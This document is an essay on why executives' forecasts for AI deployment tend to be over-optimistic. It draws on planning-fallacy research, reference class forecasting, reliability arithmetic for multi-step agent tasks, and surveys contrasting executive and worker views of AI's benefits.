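# Executive overconfidence about AI deployment timelines, and reference class forecasting as a correction

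## Deployment forecasts and the planning fallacy

A deployment forecast states when an organisation will have a new technology in routine use, and usually its expected cost and benefits. Company leaders now make many such forecasts about artificial intelligence. Psychologists have been studying how people predict their own projects since the 1970s, and planning scholars have studied forecasts for railways, bridges and tunnels. Both groups have repeatedly found that these predictions tend to be too optimistic. The best-known remedy is reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's outcome from the results of similar past projects instead of from its own plan.

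Suppose a retailer has tried out an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can carry out a task by itself, such as finding an order and issuing a refund. A small team used it for two months on questions about late deliveries, and it did well. The chief operating officer tells the board that the agent will run customer service in six months.

The trial was a pilot, meaning a limited run with few users, chosen data or close supervision. The officer is promising production, which is routine use in real work with someone accountable for the results. The deployment timeline is the time from the pilot to a stated level of production use or benefit, here six months. "Run customer service" is too vague to set that level, since it could mean that the agent answers every first message or that it resolves nine in ten complaints without human help. Unless the board sets a level now, nobody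 can check the forecast later.

Even a well-specified forecast can be wrong about the date, the cost, the benefit, or whether the project finishes at all, and these errors don't always occur together. The agent might go live in month six, on budget, but answer so poorly that customers ring back. Or the company might cancel it in month nine. Cancellations are easy to miss in the statistics, because a cancelled project has no completion date and so can't be counted in an average delay.

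### Three meanings of overconfidence

If the agent took eighteen months, most people would call the officer overconfident. The word covers several different errors. Researchers often treated them as one, so Moore and Healy (2008) distinguished them in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*.

- Overestimation is expecting a better result than one gets. A student thinks she answered five of ten quiz questions correctly, and she got three.
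- Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others. She thinks she came top, and half the class beat her.
- Overprecision is being too sure of one's figure. Researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, say, and such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

The officer could make any one of these mistakes without the others. The six-month estimate may be too early, the prediction that the company will get there before its competitors may be wrong, and the range of five to seven months may be far too narrow even if its middle is reasonable.

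Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks, people overestimate their own results but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks both errors reverse. So if executives say in a survey that their company lags behind its rivals on AI, that is weak evidence about whether their deployment dates are realistic.

Moore and Healy explain overestimation without assuming vanity. Someone who has just taken a quiz has only a rough impression of her score, so she sensibly adjusts her estimate part of the way towards what she expected beforehand. If the quiz was harder than she expected, her estimate will be too high. Similarly, if AI deployment in general is harder than anyone had reason to expect, even careful forecasters could miss their dates, at least until they have seen enough results. A run of missed dates therefore doesn't quite prove bias. Stronger evidence would be that forecasters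 kept missing in the same direction once they had a record to consult.

Psychologists disagree about whether overconfidence comes from the person or the situation. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, compared people's overconfidence across topics, dates and ways of measuring it, and found mixed evidence of a stable trait. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, found a common core to all three forms of overconfidence, which was stable over short and long periods and correlated with narcissism, among other traits. If that finding holds, a board has some reason to ask who is making the forecast. Research on planning mostly examines how people make forecasts, and a flawed method could mislead modest people too.

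### The curriculum team

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recounts the standard example of the planning fallacy, a mistake of his own. In the 1970s he persuaded officials in the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course in judgment and decision making, and he put together a team to design it and write the textbook. The team included experienced teachers, some of his students, and Seymour Fox, an expert on curricula and dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. They met every Friday afternoon. After about a year they had written a detailed outline and a couple of chapters and had run a few trial lessons, and they felt the project was going well.

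Kahneman then asked everyone to write down, privately, how long it would take to hand the ministry a finished draft. The answers clustered around two years, ranging from one and a half to two and a half. Next he asked Fox how long other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing had needed from the same stage. After some thought, Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished. Of those that did, he could not recall any that took less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman asked how the present team compared with the others in skill and resources, and Fox put it a little below average.

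Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was within the group's range. The team discussed the news for a few minutes and carried on. The book took another eight years, by which time Kahneman had left the team and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm. The group had underestimated the time needed by a factor of four and had never considered that the project might fail. Nobody ever used the book, so the work brought no benefit, though a list of projects would count it as completed.

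Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named the two ways of forecasting in this story. The inside view is a forecast based on the project's own details and plan. The team extrapolated from the number of chapters it had to write and the time the first two had taken, although the early chapters were easier than the rest and everyone's commitment was at its peak. The outside view is a forecast based on the results of similar past projects, which Fox supplied once someone asked him. Those past projects are the reference class, and the share of them with a given outcome, such as the 40% that never finished, is a base rate.

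The result of eight years fell within the predicted range of seven to ten, but Kahneman calls this a fluke and does not want anyone to count it as evidence for the outside view. Fox was working from memory, with an unknown number of teams in mind. Kahneman's general argument is only that a well-chosen class of past cases gives a rough idea of where the answer lies, and sometimes shows that the plan-based estimate is far off.

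### Why plans come out short

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called the team's kind of error the planning fallacy, the tendency to forecast that a task will go better than similar past tasks went. They were writing mainly about time and cost. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Bent Flyvbjerg (2006) extends the term to underestimated risks and overestimated benefits, which is the sense that fits the retailer's agent.

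Part of the explanation is probability. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, no workers strike, the weather is good, and so on. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. Suppose the agent's rollout depends on ten things, including access to the billing system, legal approval and staff training, and each has a 90% chance of going to plan. If they are independent, the chance that all ten go to plan is 0.9^10, or about 35%. (If the risks tend to occur together, the chance is higher, but it reaches 90% only if the ten always succeed or fail together.) A planner who checks the items one by one may overlook the combined risk because each item looks fairly safe.

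Planners often know this and add a margin. Kahneman and Tversky doubted that the margin would be big enough, because people stay too close to their original figure. The more cautious members of the curriculum team had probably added a few months, but they needed about six more years.

### An experiment with student theses

People are more likely to retell the story of a disastrous textbook than of one that came out on time, so stories cannot show how common the error is. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, looked for it in ordinary work. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were nearing the end of an honours thesis, and asked each to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit it. They also asked for a date if everything went as well as possible, and another if everything went as badly as possible.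 The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in, so the result did not depend on the students' memories.

On average, the students expected to need 33.9 days but took 55.5, or 64% longer. Only 11 of the 37 finished by their own best estimate. The worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half had finished even by then. These averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later.

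Students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times, so the predictions ranked students roughly correctly even though they were too early on average. The gap was smaller when Buehler and his co-authors asked other students about assignments due within a couple of weeks. Those who finished had expected to take 6.0 days and took 7.1. Students were also overconfident: in another of the experiments, they were 74% sure, on average, of their dates for academic work, but met only 37% of them.

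### Knowing the record without using it

Fox's first estimate in the curriculum story is puzzling because he already knew the statistics. One reason people don't use such knowledge is that forecasting turns their attention to the future. When Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting, 71% of the students' thoughts concerned plans for the task and how it would go, 3% concerned possible obstacles, and 1% concerned problems with past work. People also explain away their past delays. When asked why an earlier project had run late, students gave causes that were more temporary and more specific to that project than those they gave for a friend's lateness. If last year's chatbot was late because a supplier went bankrupt, and this year's supplier is sound, last year's delay seems irrelevant to the new forecast.

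Familiarity with the project makes this worse. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a strong tendency among decision makers to treat each problem as unique, and Kahneman and Tversky thought that detailed knowledge of a case, or deep involvement in it, could hide the relevance of other cases. The officer who watched the pilot every week may be the least likely to think of other companies' agents. Kahneman and Tversky compared the error to a visual illusion, which still looks right to someone who knows it is wrong. They suggested changing the question, because an expert who is asked what a new product will cost to develop adds up the costs of its parts. The same expert is more likely to think of how other budgets turned out when asked by what percentage the product will exceed its budget.

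Buehler and colleagues tested whether reminding people of their past completion times would correct their predictions. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour, due in one or two weeks. Students with no reminder predicted that they would finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Others first recalled when they usually finished such assignments, typically about a day before the deadline, and were told to keep this in mind. They predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3, so the reminder made little difference. The remaining students had to work out the date they would finish if they behaved as usual, then write a plausible account of how that would happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

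The reminder removed the students' optimistic bias but did not make their predictions more accurate. The typical prediction was still off by about two days, as it was without a reminder, but the errors now fell in both directions. Predicting their usual finishing time would have made the forecasts worse, because the students finished this exercise well before then. Other students also overestimated when they predicted finishing times for the group without a reminder, saying 8.5 days on average against the actual 6.8.

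Rebecca Friesdorf's dissertation *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (2020), which Buehler supervised, also found that people who knew about the bias did not correct for it. In two studies with 322 participants, people said on average that they tended to finish slightly later than they predicted, but this awareness did not make their next prediction less optimistic. In a later study, which lost some of its data to a programming error, 109 of 240 participants had already heard of the planning fallacy, and their predictions were no less biased than the others'. A structured exercise in which people listed similar past projects and used those results to make the new forecast reduced the bias in three of four studies.

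Findings about students with assignments may not apply to executives with budgets. In *Survival of the Un-fittest*, Flyvbjerg (2009) objects that the experiments come mainly from simple, non-professional settings, and he finds it unlikely that a whole profession of forecasters would repeat one honest mistake for decades without learning. But Kahneman and Tversky cite engineers who underestimated how long repairs to power stations would take, and they note that the fallacy often appears even where people are penalized for underestimating. Flyvbjerg also accepts that optimism is a credible explanation when someone is estimating a kind of project for the first or second time. Many executives who plan to hand customer service to an AI agent are probably in roughly that position.

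This work suggests two claims about AI that need evidence of their own. The first is that leaders' AI timelines are too optimistic, so that systems arrive later than forecast, cost more, do less or never get finished. The second is that records of past projects would improve the forecasts. The second claim could be false even if the first is true, because AI changes so fast that few past projects may be similar enough to learn from.

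## Why a good AI demonstration is weak evidence about a company-wide rollout

In May 2026 Aaron Levie, who co-founded and runs the document-management company Box, suggested in a post on X why chief executives in particular might expect too much of AI (TechSpot, 2026). He mockingly called the problem "AI psychosis" and attributed it to executives' distance from the "last mile" of work. In his account, they try the tools themselves and get a clean result, but overlook the "next 10 or 20 things" that somebody else has to do before the company can depend on an agent's results.

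He gave two examples. An executive who builds a prototype by describing it to an AI model doesn't have to review the code before it ships. Someone else generates a contract and is impressed, but hasn't verified the terms before it goes to the other party. That person also didn't have to "wire up all the past contracts", a line quoted in *Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering from 'AI psychosis'* (Angelo, 2026).

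Levie includes himself. He recalled in a June online interview, CXOTalk's *Box CEO Aaron Levie*, that his first prototypes and market research with AI made him think "this thing is going to just automate everything". It took him perhaps a couple of weeks to get past that, as he noticed the bugs, the security problems, and reports that drew on the wrong data. He said the feeling returns when a new model comes out.

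Levie has a commercial interest here. His company, Box, counts 68% of the Fortune 500 as customers and benefits if executives conclude that agents need well-organised documents and careful permissions. But he also promotes AI agents and invests in AI companies, so he has little reason to talk the technology down. His evidence is his own experience and that of people he knows, but anyone can check much of the argument with arithmetic instead of relying on his authority.

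### Choosing which attempt to show

Suppose an AI tool drafts an acceptable contract 30% of the time. Someone who tries it five times has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of getting at least one acceptable draft, and will naturally show colleagues that one. This needn't be dishonest, since people reword a request when the first answer disappoints them and see the early failures as part of learning to use the tool. Levie told CXOTalk that he often prototypes in parallel, and that one could have five versions running at once. That is sensible for a prototype, where one good version is enough, but a company needs every contract it sends out to be right.

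A good draft is weak evidence if the presenter picked it from several attempts. Suppose a board thinks it equally likely that the tool succeeds 30% of the time or 90% of the time. If the board is shown the best of five attempts, and it is good, the chance that the success rate is 90% rises only from 50% to 55%, because a tool with a 30% success rate would usually have produced at least one good draft too. A single attempt in front of the board, on a contract the board picked, would raise the chance to 75% if it succeeded, and five successes out of five would raise it above 99%. A board can therefore learn more from a demonstration by asking how many attempts there were and who chose the task. The same applies when a company runs five pilots and tells the board about the one that worked.

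A pilot is better evidence than a demonstration because it covers many attempts, but people also choose which cases go into a pilot. The retailer's agent spent two months answering questions about late deliveries. Its record is good evidence of how it handles those questions, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle damaged goods and disputed charges, which the chief operating officer was promising it would also cover.

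*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes this kind of inference as a fallacy of composition. A model that detects pneumonia well on chest scans may seem good at diagnosis in general, but it could fail on rarer diseases or on scans from a different population. With people, the inference often works. A junior lawyer who drafts a good supply agreement can probably also notice when two of its clauses contradict each other. But AI models have a less familiar pattern of strengths, and *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to go together even after seeing evidence that they don't.

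*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. Online participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The study collected almost 19,000 such judgements. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so they don't simply assume that a model that can do one thing can do everything. But where mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because a short exchange left people overconfident about what the large models could do. The participants were not executives and the models were of GPT-4's generation, so the result gives some reason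 to suspect that executives make the same mistake today, but doesn't measure how often.

### Twenty steps in a row

The retailer's rollout depended on ten conditions that each had to hold once. An agent has to get a similar series of steps right on every task. To settle a complaint, it might have to identify the customer, find the order, read the delivery record, and apply the right refund rule. If a task has 20 independent steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, all 20 succeed 0.98^20, or 67%, of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is 36%.

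If 95% of steps are done correctly and a reviewer catches and corrects 90% of the errors, only 0.5% of steps still go wrong, and the share of tasks with no remaining error rises to about 90%.

| Reliability of each step | All 20 steps right, no checking | All 20 right if checks catch 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 96% |
| 95% | 36% | 90% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% |

A company can get reliable results from an error-prone tool if it pays people to check the output. If the tool gets each step of a 20-step task right 95% of the time, 100 tasks contain 2,000 steps and about 100 errors, and a reviewer who catches 90% of errors has to check all 2,000 steps to find about 90 of them. Executives watching a demonstration don't see that cost. They may not see the errors either. The tool completes all 20 steps correctly 36% of the time, so five attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least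 one flawless run, which may be the one executives are shown.

These calculations assume that errors occur independently at each step, which is often untrue. If 5% of a company's contracts are illegible scans on which the tool gets every step wrong, and it handles the rest perfectly, each step is 95% reliable on average, but 95% of the contracts come out right, not 36%. Real tools fall somewhere between these cases. Many errors are also harmless, and an agent may detect and correct its own mistakes. The checking column, however, can be too optimistic, because both the model and the lawyer may miss a clause that is wrong but reads well.

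### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, measures the gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently. It uses 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

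The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 out of 16. The same five models averaged 86%. All five could solve at least one question in every family, so someone with enough tries could have put on a good demonstration of any of them on any kind of puzzle. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when the test required consistency. A buyer who watched each model answer a few questions would probably not have noticed a difference.

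The results also show that a model's tries are not independent. The weakest of the five models, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right on 95.6% of single tries. If all 16 tries in a family were independent, it would get through a family without error only 49% of the time, but it did so 80.5% of the time, because a model that gets a question right once tends to get it right again. Models also tend to repeat their mistakes. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and asking again would not have helped with those. A second model might not have helped much either, since in one family 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A company that plans to have one AI system check another's work should find out whether the two make the same mistakes.

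The test provides little evidence of how often a business workflow would fail. It includes only questions that made at least one model fail during development, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary requests. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters more for inspecting shelves than for drafting contracts. Each question took a single exchange, with no tools, no colleague to check the answer and no later steps that an error could affect. People answered the original questions in the final set correctly 91% of the time, and nobody tested whether they could do so 16 times in a row. A company choosing an agent should compare the agent with its current staff and procedures, which also produce errors.

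### From a draft contract to a contract system

Even if the model were perfectly reliable, most of Levie's "10 or 20 things" would still need to be done. The following case is invented, but many of its obstacles come from his interview.

The retailer's chief executive asks an AI model for a supply agreement with a packaging company, and a minute later she has a readable twelve-page draft. She asks the legal department to give the tool to all forty of the company's buyers.

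The draft uses generic terms, and the lawyers want the retailer's own. Those terms are in past contracts, which are stored across three computer systems and various email folders. Some contracts exist only as scans, and for others nobody is sure which version the parties signed. Somebody has to find the signed versions and move them to a place where the tool can read them.

That creates a problem with permissions, because a packaging buyer shouldn't be able to use the tool to look up the finance director's employment contract. Levie says companies have often relied on "security through obscurity", where staff technically have access to sensitive files but don't know where to find them. An agent that searches everything removes that protection. The tool also has to connect to the purchasing system, so that prices and delivery dates match the order, and to whatever the company uses to collect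 signatures.

Legal review is harder to speed up. An engineer can test new code to see whether anything broke, but nobody can compute whether a contract is correct, as Levie told CXOTalk. The other party has to mark it up, and occasionally a court has to interpret it. So at first, a lawyer reads every draft. If a contract used to take a lawyer ten hours, including three for drafting, instant drafting saves at most 30% of that time, and less if an unfamiliar draft takes longer to check.

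The buyers need training, since most of them can't tell a weak liability clause from a strong one. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 financial executives in which untrained staff, privacy and doubts about the technology itself were among the main reasons for not investing in AI. Some suppliers will insist on their own form or want the contract under German law, and the company has to decide in advance which of these requests the tool should pass to a person. Even if many people use the tool, it is not in production until the company settles who answers for a contract that goes out with no limit on liability: the buyer who requested it, the lawyer who skimmed it, or the department that approved the tool.

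Agents can do some of this work, and might sort the old contracts faster than any paralegal. Levie says companies sometimes get lucky and an agent fits easily into an existing process. More often they have to redesign it. A faster model does not make the packaging company's lawyers reply sooner, and it can't determine whom the retailer will hold responsible.

### What leaders learn by using the tools

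Levie's remedy is for executives to use AI "a *ton*", until they have seen both what it can do and how much work surrounds it. This is a fair objection to treating hands-on experience as only a source of error. A chief executive who has used an agent every day for two months knows things about its failures that she would not learn from a sales presentation. CUHK Business School describes research in which employees who were too sceptical of AI corrected their beliefs through direct experience, so experience can raise low expectations as well as lower high ones.

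The arithmetic of chained steps can also make agents look worse than they are. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and such tasks involve far more than 20 steps. A coding agent can do much of its own checking by running the tests, seeing what failed and trying again. Levie says that engineering projects that once took a year can now take about two months. He expects the same gains to take years to spread through other office work, where it is harder to verify results and to give agents the right data. An executive who has watched an agent build working software has seen a real ability, but the demonstration is weaker evidence of how well agents would handle contracts.

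Kelly and colleagues cite 2026 research by Rabanser and others, which found that, on various tests, agents' consistency from one run to the next had improved more slowly than their accuracy.

A failed demonstration is weak evidence too. Levie thinks companies should retry almost any failed AI project after six months, because the models improve quickly. The day before his interview, Box had succeeded in using Anthropic's Fable model for something that the older Opus 4.8 could not do. An executive who gave up on AI after a bad answer last year may now be too pessimistic about deployment dates.

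No study appears to have tested whether using AI personally makes executives' forecasts too optimistic. The nearest experiments told people about AI rather than having them use it. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed about 2,000 American and British managers one of three short videos. The video about AI's productivity benefits had no significant average effect on managers' plans to adopt AI, perhaps because most were already optimistic. It did make managers who were less familiar with AI more willing to advocate it.

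*Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which German tax advisers initially gave lower estimates than government researchers of how much of their profession's work a computer could do. The advisers raised their estimates when they saw the researchers' figures, but those figures describe only what is technically possible. The official estimate for tax clerks was 100%, yet firms still employ them. An adviser who gave a lower number may have had a better idea of what firms would actually automate.

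Levie's account suggests, more specifically, that executives' forecasts should become more optimistic after their first few sessions with a new model and less optimistic after some weeks of heavy use. Executives who use AI for only 1.5 hours a week, the average reported in *Firm Data on AI* by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, might never reach the second stage. To test this, researchers could randomly assign executives to a few days of use, two months of use or none, ask each when a specified system will be in production, and compare their answers with the actual date. A survey showing only that heavier users make more optimistic forecasts would not be an adequate test, because executives who already expect a lot from AI probably use it more.

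## What executives, employees and company figures say about AI's current benefits

Executives usually base their predictions of what AI will do for their company next year on what it seems to be doing now. If they overestimate its current benefits, even a sensible extrapolation will be too high. The best evidence on this comes from a survey of 734 financial executives by Baslandze and colleagues, who asked about AI's benefits in two ways that should produce consistent answers.

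Most respondents were chief financial officers. The majority, 602, belong to a panel that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, and they answered in November and early December 2025. About a quarter of the panel replied. The median firm had 118 employees and $46 million in revenue, so the results mostly describe small and medium-sized businesses, not the corporations whose AI plans make the news. The researchers work for Duke and the Federal Reserve and do not sell AI products.

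### Two ways to measure one gain

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) reproduce the questions in the *Internet Appendix* to their paper. Each executive said how the firm's use of AI had affected outcomes including output per worker, revenue and total employment over the past twelve months. They chose from bands such as "1 to 5%" up or down, "5.1 to 10%" or "little to no change". The researchers then replaced each band with its midpoint, so 1 to 5% became 3%.

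The answer about output per worker is the perceived gain. The researchers calculated another figure, the implied gain, from the answers about revenue and employment:

implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

(Strictly, these are changes in logarithms, but for changes of a few per cent the two almost coincide.)

Suppose a firm has 100 employees and revenue of $40 million, or $400,000 per employee. Its finance chief thinks AI raised revenue by 1 to 5%, which counts as 3%, and left employment unchanged. The implied gain in revenue per employee is 3% − 0% = 3%, which brings it to $412,000. But when asked directly about output per worker, she picks "5.1 to 10%", which counts as about 7.5%. Her perceived gain is 4.5 percentage points higher than the gain her other answers imply. If she had also thought that AI reduced employment by 1 to 5%, the implied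 gain would have been 3% − (−3%) = 6%, close to the 7.5% she reported.

The finance chiefs in the sample perceived an average gain from AI of 1.8% in 2025, but their answers about revenue and employment implied an average gain of 0.6%. A minority of firms account for both averages. At least half of the executives perceived no gain, and at least three-quarters gave answers that implied none.

The implied figure is based on executives' guesses about how much revenue AI brought in, because company accounts record only total revenue. Finance chiefs know their total sales, which they see every quarter. When Baslandze and colleagues averaged the panel's year-ahead forecasts of sales, prices and wages by industry, the forecasts came close to what the same firms later reported. But executives receive no figure for the sales that AI produced, so they can't check their guesses in the same way. The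 survey therefore compares two opinions held by the same person, and either could be wrong.

The answer bands may also create part of the mismatch. Suppose AI raised revenue by 0.8% and reduced employment by 0.7%, so output per worker rose by 1.5%. An accurate executive would choose "little to no change" for revenue and employment and "1 to 5%" for output per worker. Her implied gain would be zero and her perceived gain 3%, the midpoint of that band. Baslandze and colleagues tested counting each band at its lowest or highest value instead, and perceived gains were still larger than implied gains. That check doesn't remove the effect, because her perceived gain would still count as at least 1% and her implied gain as zero.

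### Delay or overestimation

Baslandze and colleagues think the main explanation is delay. They compare it to the productivity J-curve, a pattern the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described in 2021. A company that adopts a major new technology has to train people, organise its data and redesign its procedures before it gets the full benefit. That work takes up staff time before it produces anything to sell.

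A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who produce 100 units of output a year. In the first year with AI, five of them spend all their time setting it up, and the other 95 each produce 3% more than before. After that, setup takes fewer people, and the benefit grows as the firm redesigns its work.

| Year | Employees on set-up | Gain for everyone else | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | none | 100 |
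| 1 | 5 | 3% | 97.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 5% | 102.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 8% | 108 |

On a graph, output dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in a J shape. An executive who says in year 1 that AI makes people 3% more productive is right about the 95 employees doing ordinary work, even though output per employee across the firm has fallen by 2%. The accounts make that year look worse than it was. They mostly record the wages of the five people on set-up as a cost, but the records those five organised and the colleagues they trained will be useful for years.

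The average implied gain in the survey was small but positive, so there was no actual dip, though a delay in AI's benefits reaching revenue could still be holding it down. Baslandze and colleagues point out that the gains executives perceived in 2025 closely match the implied gains they expected for 2026 in all four broad sectors studied. Both averages are 1.8%. This is the pattern one would expect if the benefits take about a year to show up in revenue.

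But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same people. An executive who overestimates what AI does today could easily expect next year's sales to confirm that estimate. The executives also expected their perceived gain to rise to 3.0% in 2026, which would leave it 1.2 percentage points above the implied gain, the same gap as in 2025. The median firm, counting those that spent nothing, spent about $2,000 on AI in 2025, which seems unlikely to produce a large delayed return. Staff time spent on learning and reorganising probably doesn't appear in this figure, though, and it may be the larger investment for the J-curve. Baslandze and colleagues list respondents' optimism among the study's limitations.

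The executives could also be right about output per worker even if no extra revenue follows. An analyst who finishes a report two hours early may use the time to check it again, or go home. In BCG's survey *AI at Work* (2026), 66% of frontline office staff who regularly use AI said their employer gave them little or no guidance on what to do with the time it saves. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes companies as still trying to capture more of the benefits that workers get from using AI individually. Competition can have a similar effect. If every translation agency produces 3% more pages per translator and prices fall by 3%, revenue per employee stays about the same and customers get the benefit.

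Later data could separate these explanations. The simplest step is to ask the same executives how AI affected revenue and employment in 2026. An implied gain near 1.8% would support delay as the explanation. If the gain is still about 0.6% and executives now expect the improvement in 2027, overestimation becomes more likely, although lost time and falling prices would produce the same result. A better test would use company accounts, because these answers all depend on executives' guesses about AI. Researchers could pair firms that perceived large gains in 2025 with similar firms that perceived none, and compare their growth in revenue per employee over the next two or three years. They could also measure physical output, such as insurance claims settled per employee, to see whether falling prices had hidden a real improvement.

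### Hours saved, by rank

Baslandze and colleagues surveyed only executives. Several companies have asked the same questions of executives and the people who work under them, and the executives report larger benefits.

The most widely quoted figures come from Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026). In autumn 2025, Section asked 5,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Canada, all at companies with at least 1,000 employees, how much time AI saves them each week. The *Wall Street Journal* published the answers by rank, and Solis repeats them in *CEOs Say AI Is Making Work More Efficient*. Among employees who manage nobody, 40% said AI saves them no time, and two-thirds, including that 40%, said it saves them less than two hours. Another 20% said two to four hours. Among top executives, 33% reported saving four to eight hours, 24% eight to twelve, and 19% more than twelve.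 About three-quarters of executives therefore reported saving at least four hours a week, compared with about 13% of non-managers.

Section sells AI training, software and advice to large companies, so it benefits if their leaders believe their workforce is unskilled and they have failed to notice. In the report's June edition, Section's chief executive calls top executives "delusional" about AI. But researchers with nothing to sell have found a similar pattern. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work*, a Northeastern University report. They found that the time people say they save with AI rises steeply with seniority, income and education.

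Much of that difference comes from who uses AI at all. In the Northeastern survey, 59% of workers with a graduate degree reported saving an hour or more each week, compared with 20% of those whose education ended with high school. But workers with a graduate degree were also more likely to use AI for work at least monthly (74% compared with 30%). Among users only, about 80% of those with a graduate degree and 67% of those with a high school education reported saving that much time, so the gap shrinks from 39 points to 13.

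BCG's figures by rank show the same thing on a smaller scale. It surveyed 11,749 people in a range of countries, and among those who use AI several times a week or more, 60% of leaders and 42% of frontline staff said they save at least a full workday each week. If nobody else saves that much, the shares among all leaders and all frontline staff are about 56% and 31%. (BCG sells advice on reorganising companies around AI.)

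The time savings reported by the executives Section surveyed are hard to reconcile with another survey. Zillman (2026), in *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They're hardly using it themselves*, reports that American bosses in the four-country *Firm Data on AI* survey use AI for an average of 1.7 hours a week, slightly less than the 1.8 hours that employees reported in a separate survey. A ten-minute session might replace an afternoon's reading, but saving twelve hours a week with an hour or two of use would still be remarkable. Section's respondents all work at large companies, and 57% of them use AI daily, so they may be much heavier users. Otherwise, some of them are probably overstating their savings.

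### Ratings of the company and trust in AI

Two people can report different hours saved without disagreeing, because each is describing their own work. Asana, which makes work management software, asked Australians to assess their organisations instead. It surveyed 300 senior decision-makers and 700 office workers about conditions such as how well AI fits into existing workflows and whether the organisation is ready for AI agents, and turned the answers into a score out of 100. *Australian executives & workers split on AI progress* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports an average score of 75.2 from executives and 58.2 from workers. The gap was about 23 points in organisations with 1,000 or more employees and 12 in smaller ones.

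That difference fits Levie's view that executives are too far from the "last mile" of work, since large companies have more layers between executives and that work. It also fits the opposite explanation, that workers in one department of a large company don't know what AI is doing in the others. Asana argues that AI needs information about a company's goals, people and workflows, the kind its own product organises.

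Executives in Asana's survey were more likely than workers to report one problem, that staff use AI tools the organisation hasn't approved (72% against about half). Yet 61% of executives also said that leadership has full visibility into how teams use AI, while only 36% of workers agreed. Since 72% and 61% add up to 133%, at least 33% of the executives must have said both. They may be able to see all the unapproved use, but it seems more likely that some of them know it happens and overestimate how much of it they see.

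The June edition of Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026) shows a similar disagreement among 5,026 American workers. Among top executives, 57% said AI is widely integrated into their company's workflows, compared with 18% of employees who don't manage anyone.

In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research and media company that also runs an AI conference for business leaders, surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI in their jobs, at companies with at least 100 employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of the 503 executives said they trust AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of the 2,952 employees who manage nobody. The difference can't come from non-users, since everyone surveyed uses AI, and chance is an unlikely explanation with groups of this size.

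Charter's result is weaker evidence about executives in particular, because the figure for the 1,547 managers below them was almost the same, at 34.8%. Many of those managers presumably work alongside the people who deal with AI's mistakes. If distance from the work were the whole explanation, the managers' trust should fall between that of the other two groups.

Trusting AI over oneself isn't necessarily a mistake. A sales director with a question about employment law may be right to prefer the model's answer to her own guess. Charter measured how much people say they trust AI, not whether they follow its advice on important decisions. Batchelder (2026) reports in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* that 81% of executives say they always or usually check AI's output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. Yet executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they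 doubted. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, thinks this is because executives worry less about losing their jobs over an error.

### Why both ranks could be right

Executives and employees can accurately report different time savings from AI because they do different work. Elliott told Batchelder that AI is good at summaries and high-level answers, which leaders often need, while workers deal with specifics, "where AI's gaps show". A chief executive who reads forty pages of briefing notes a day could easily save an hour by having a model condense them, while a clerk who has to find out why an invoice doesn't match its purchase order may save nothing.

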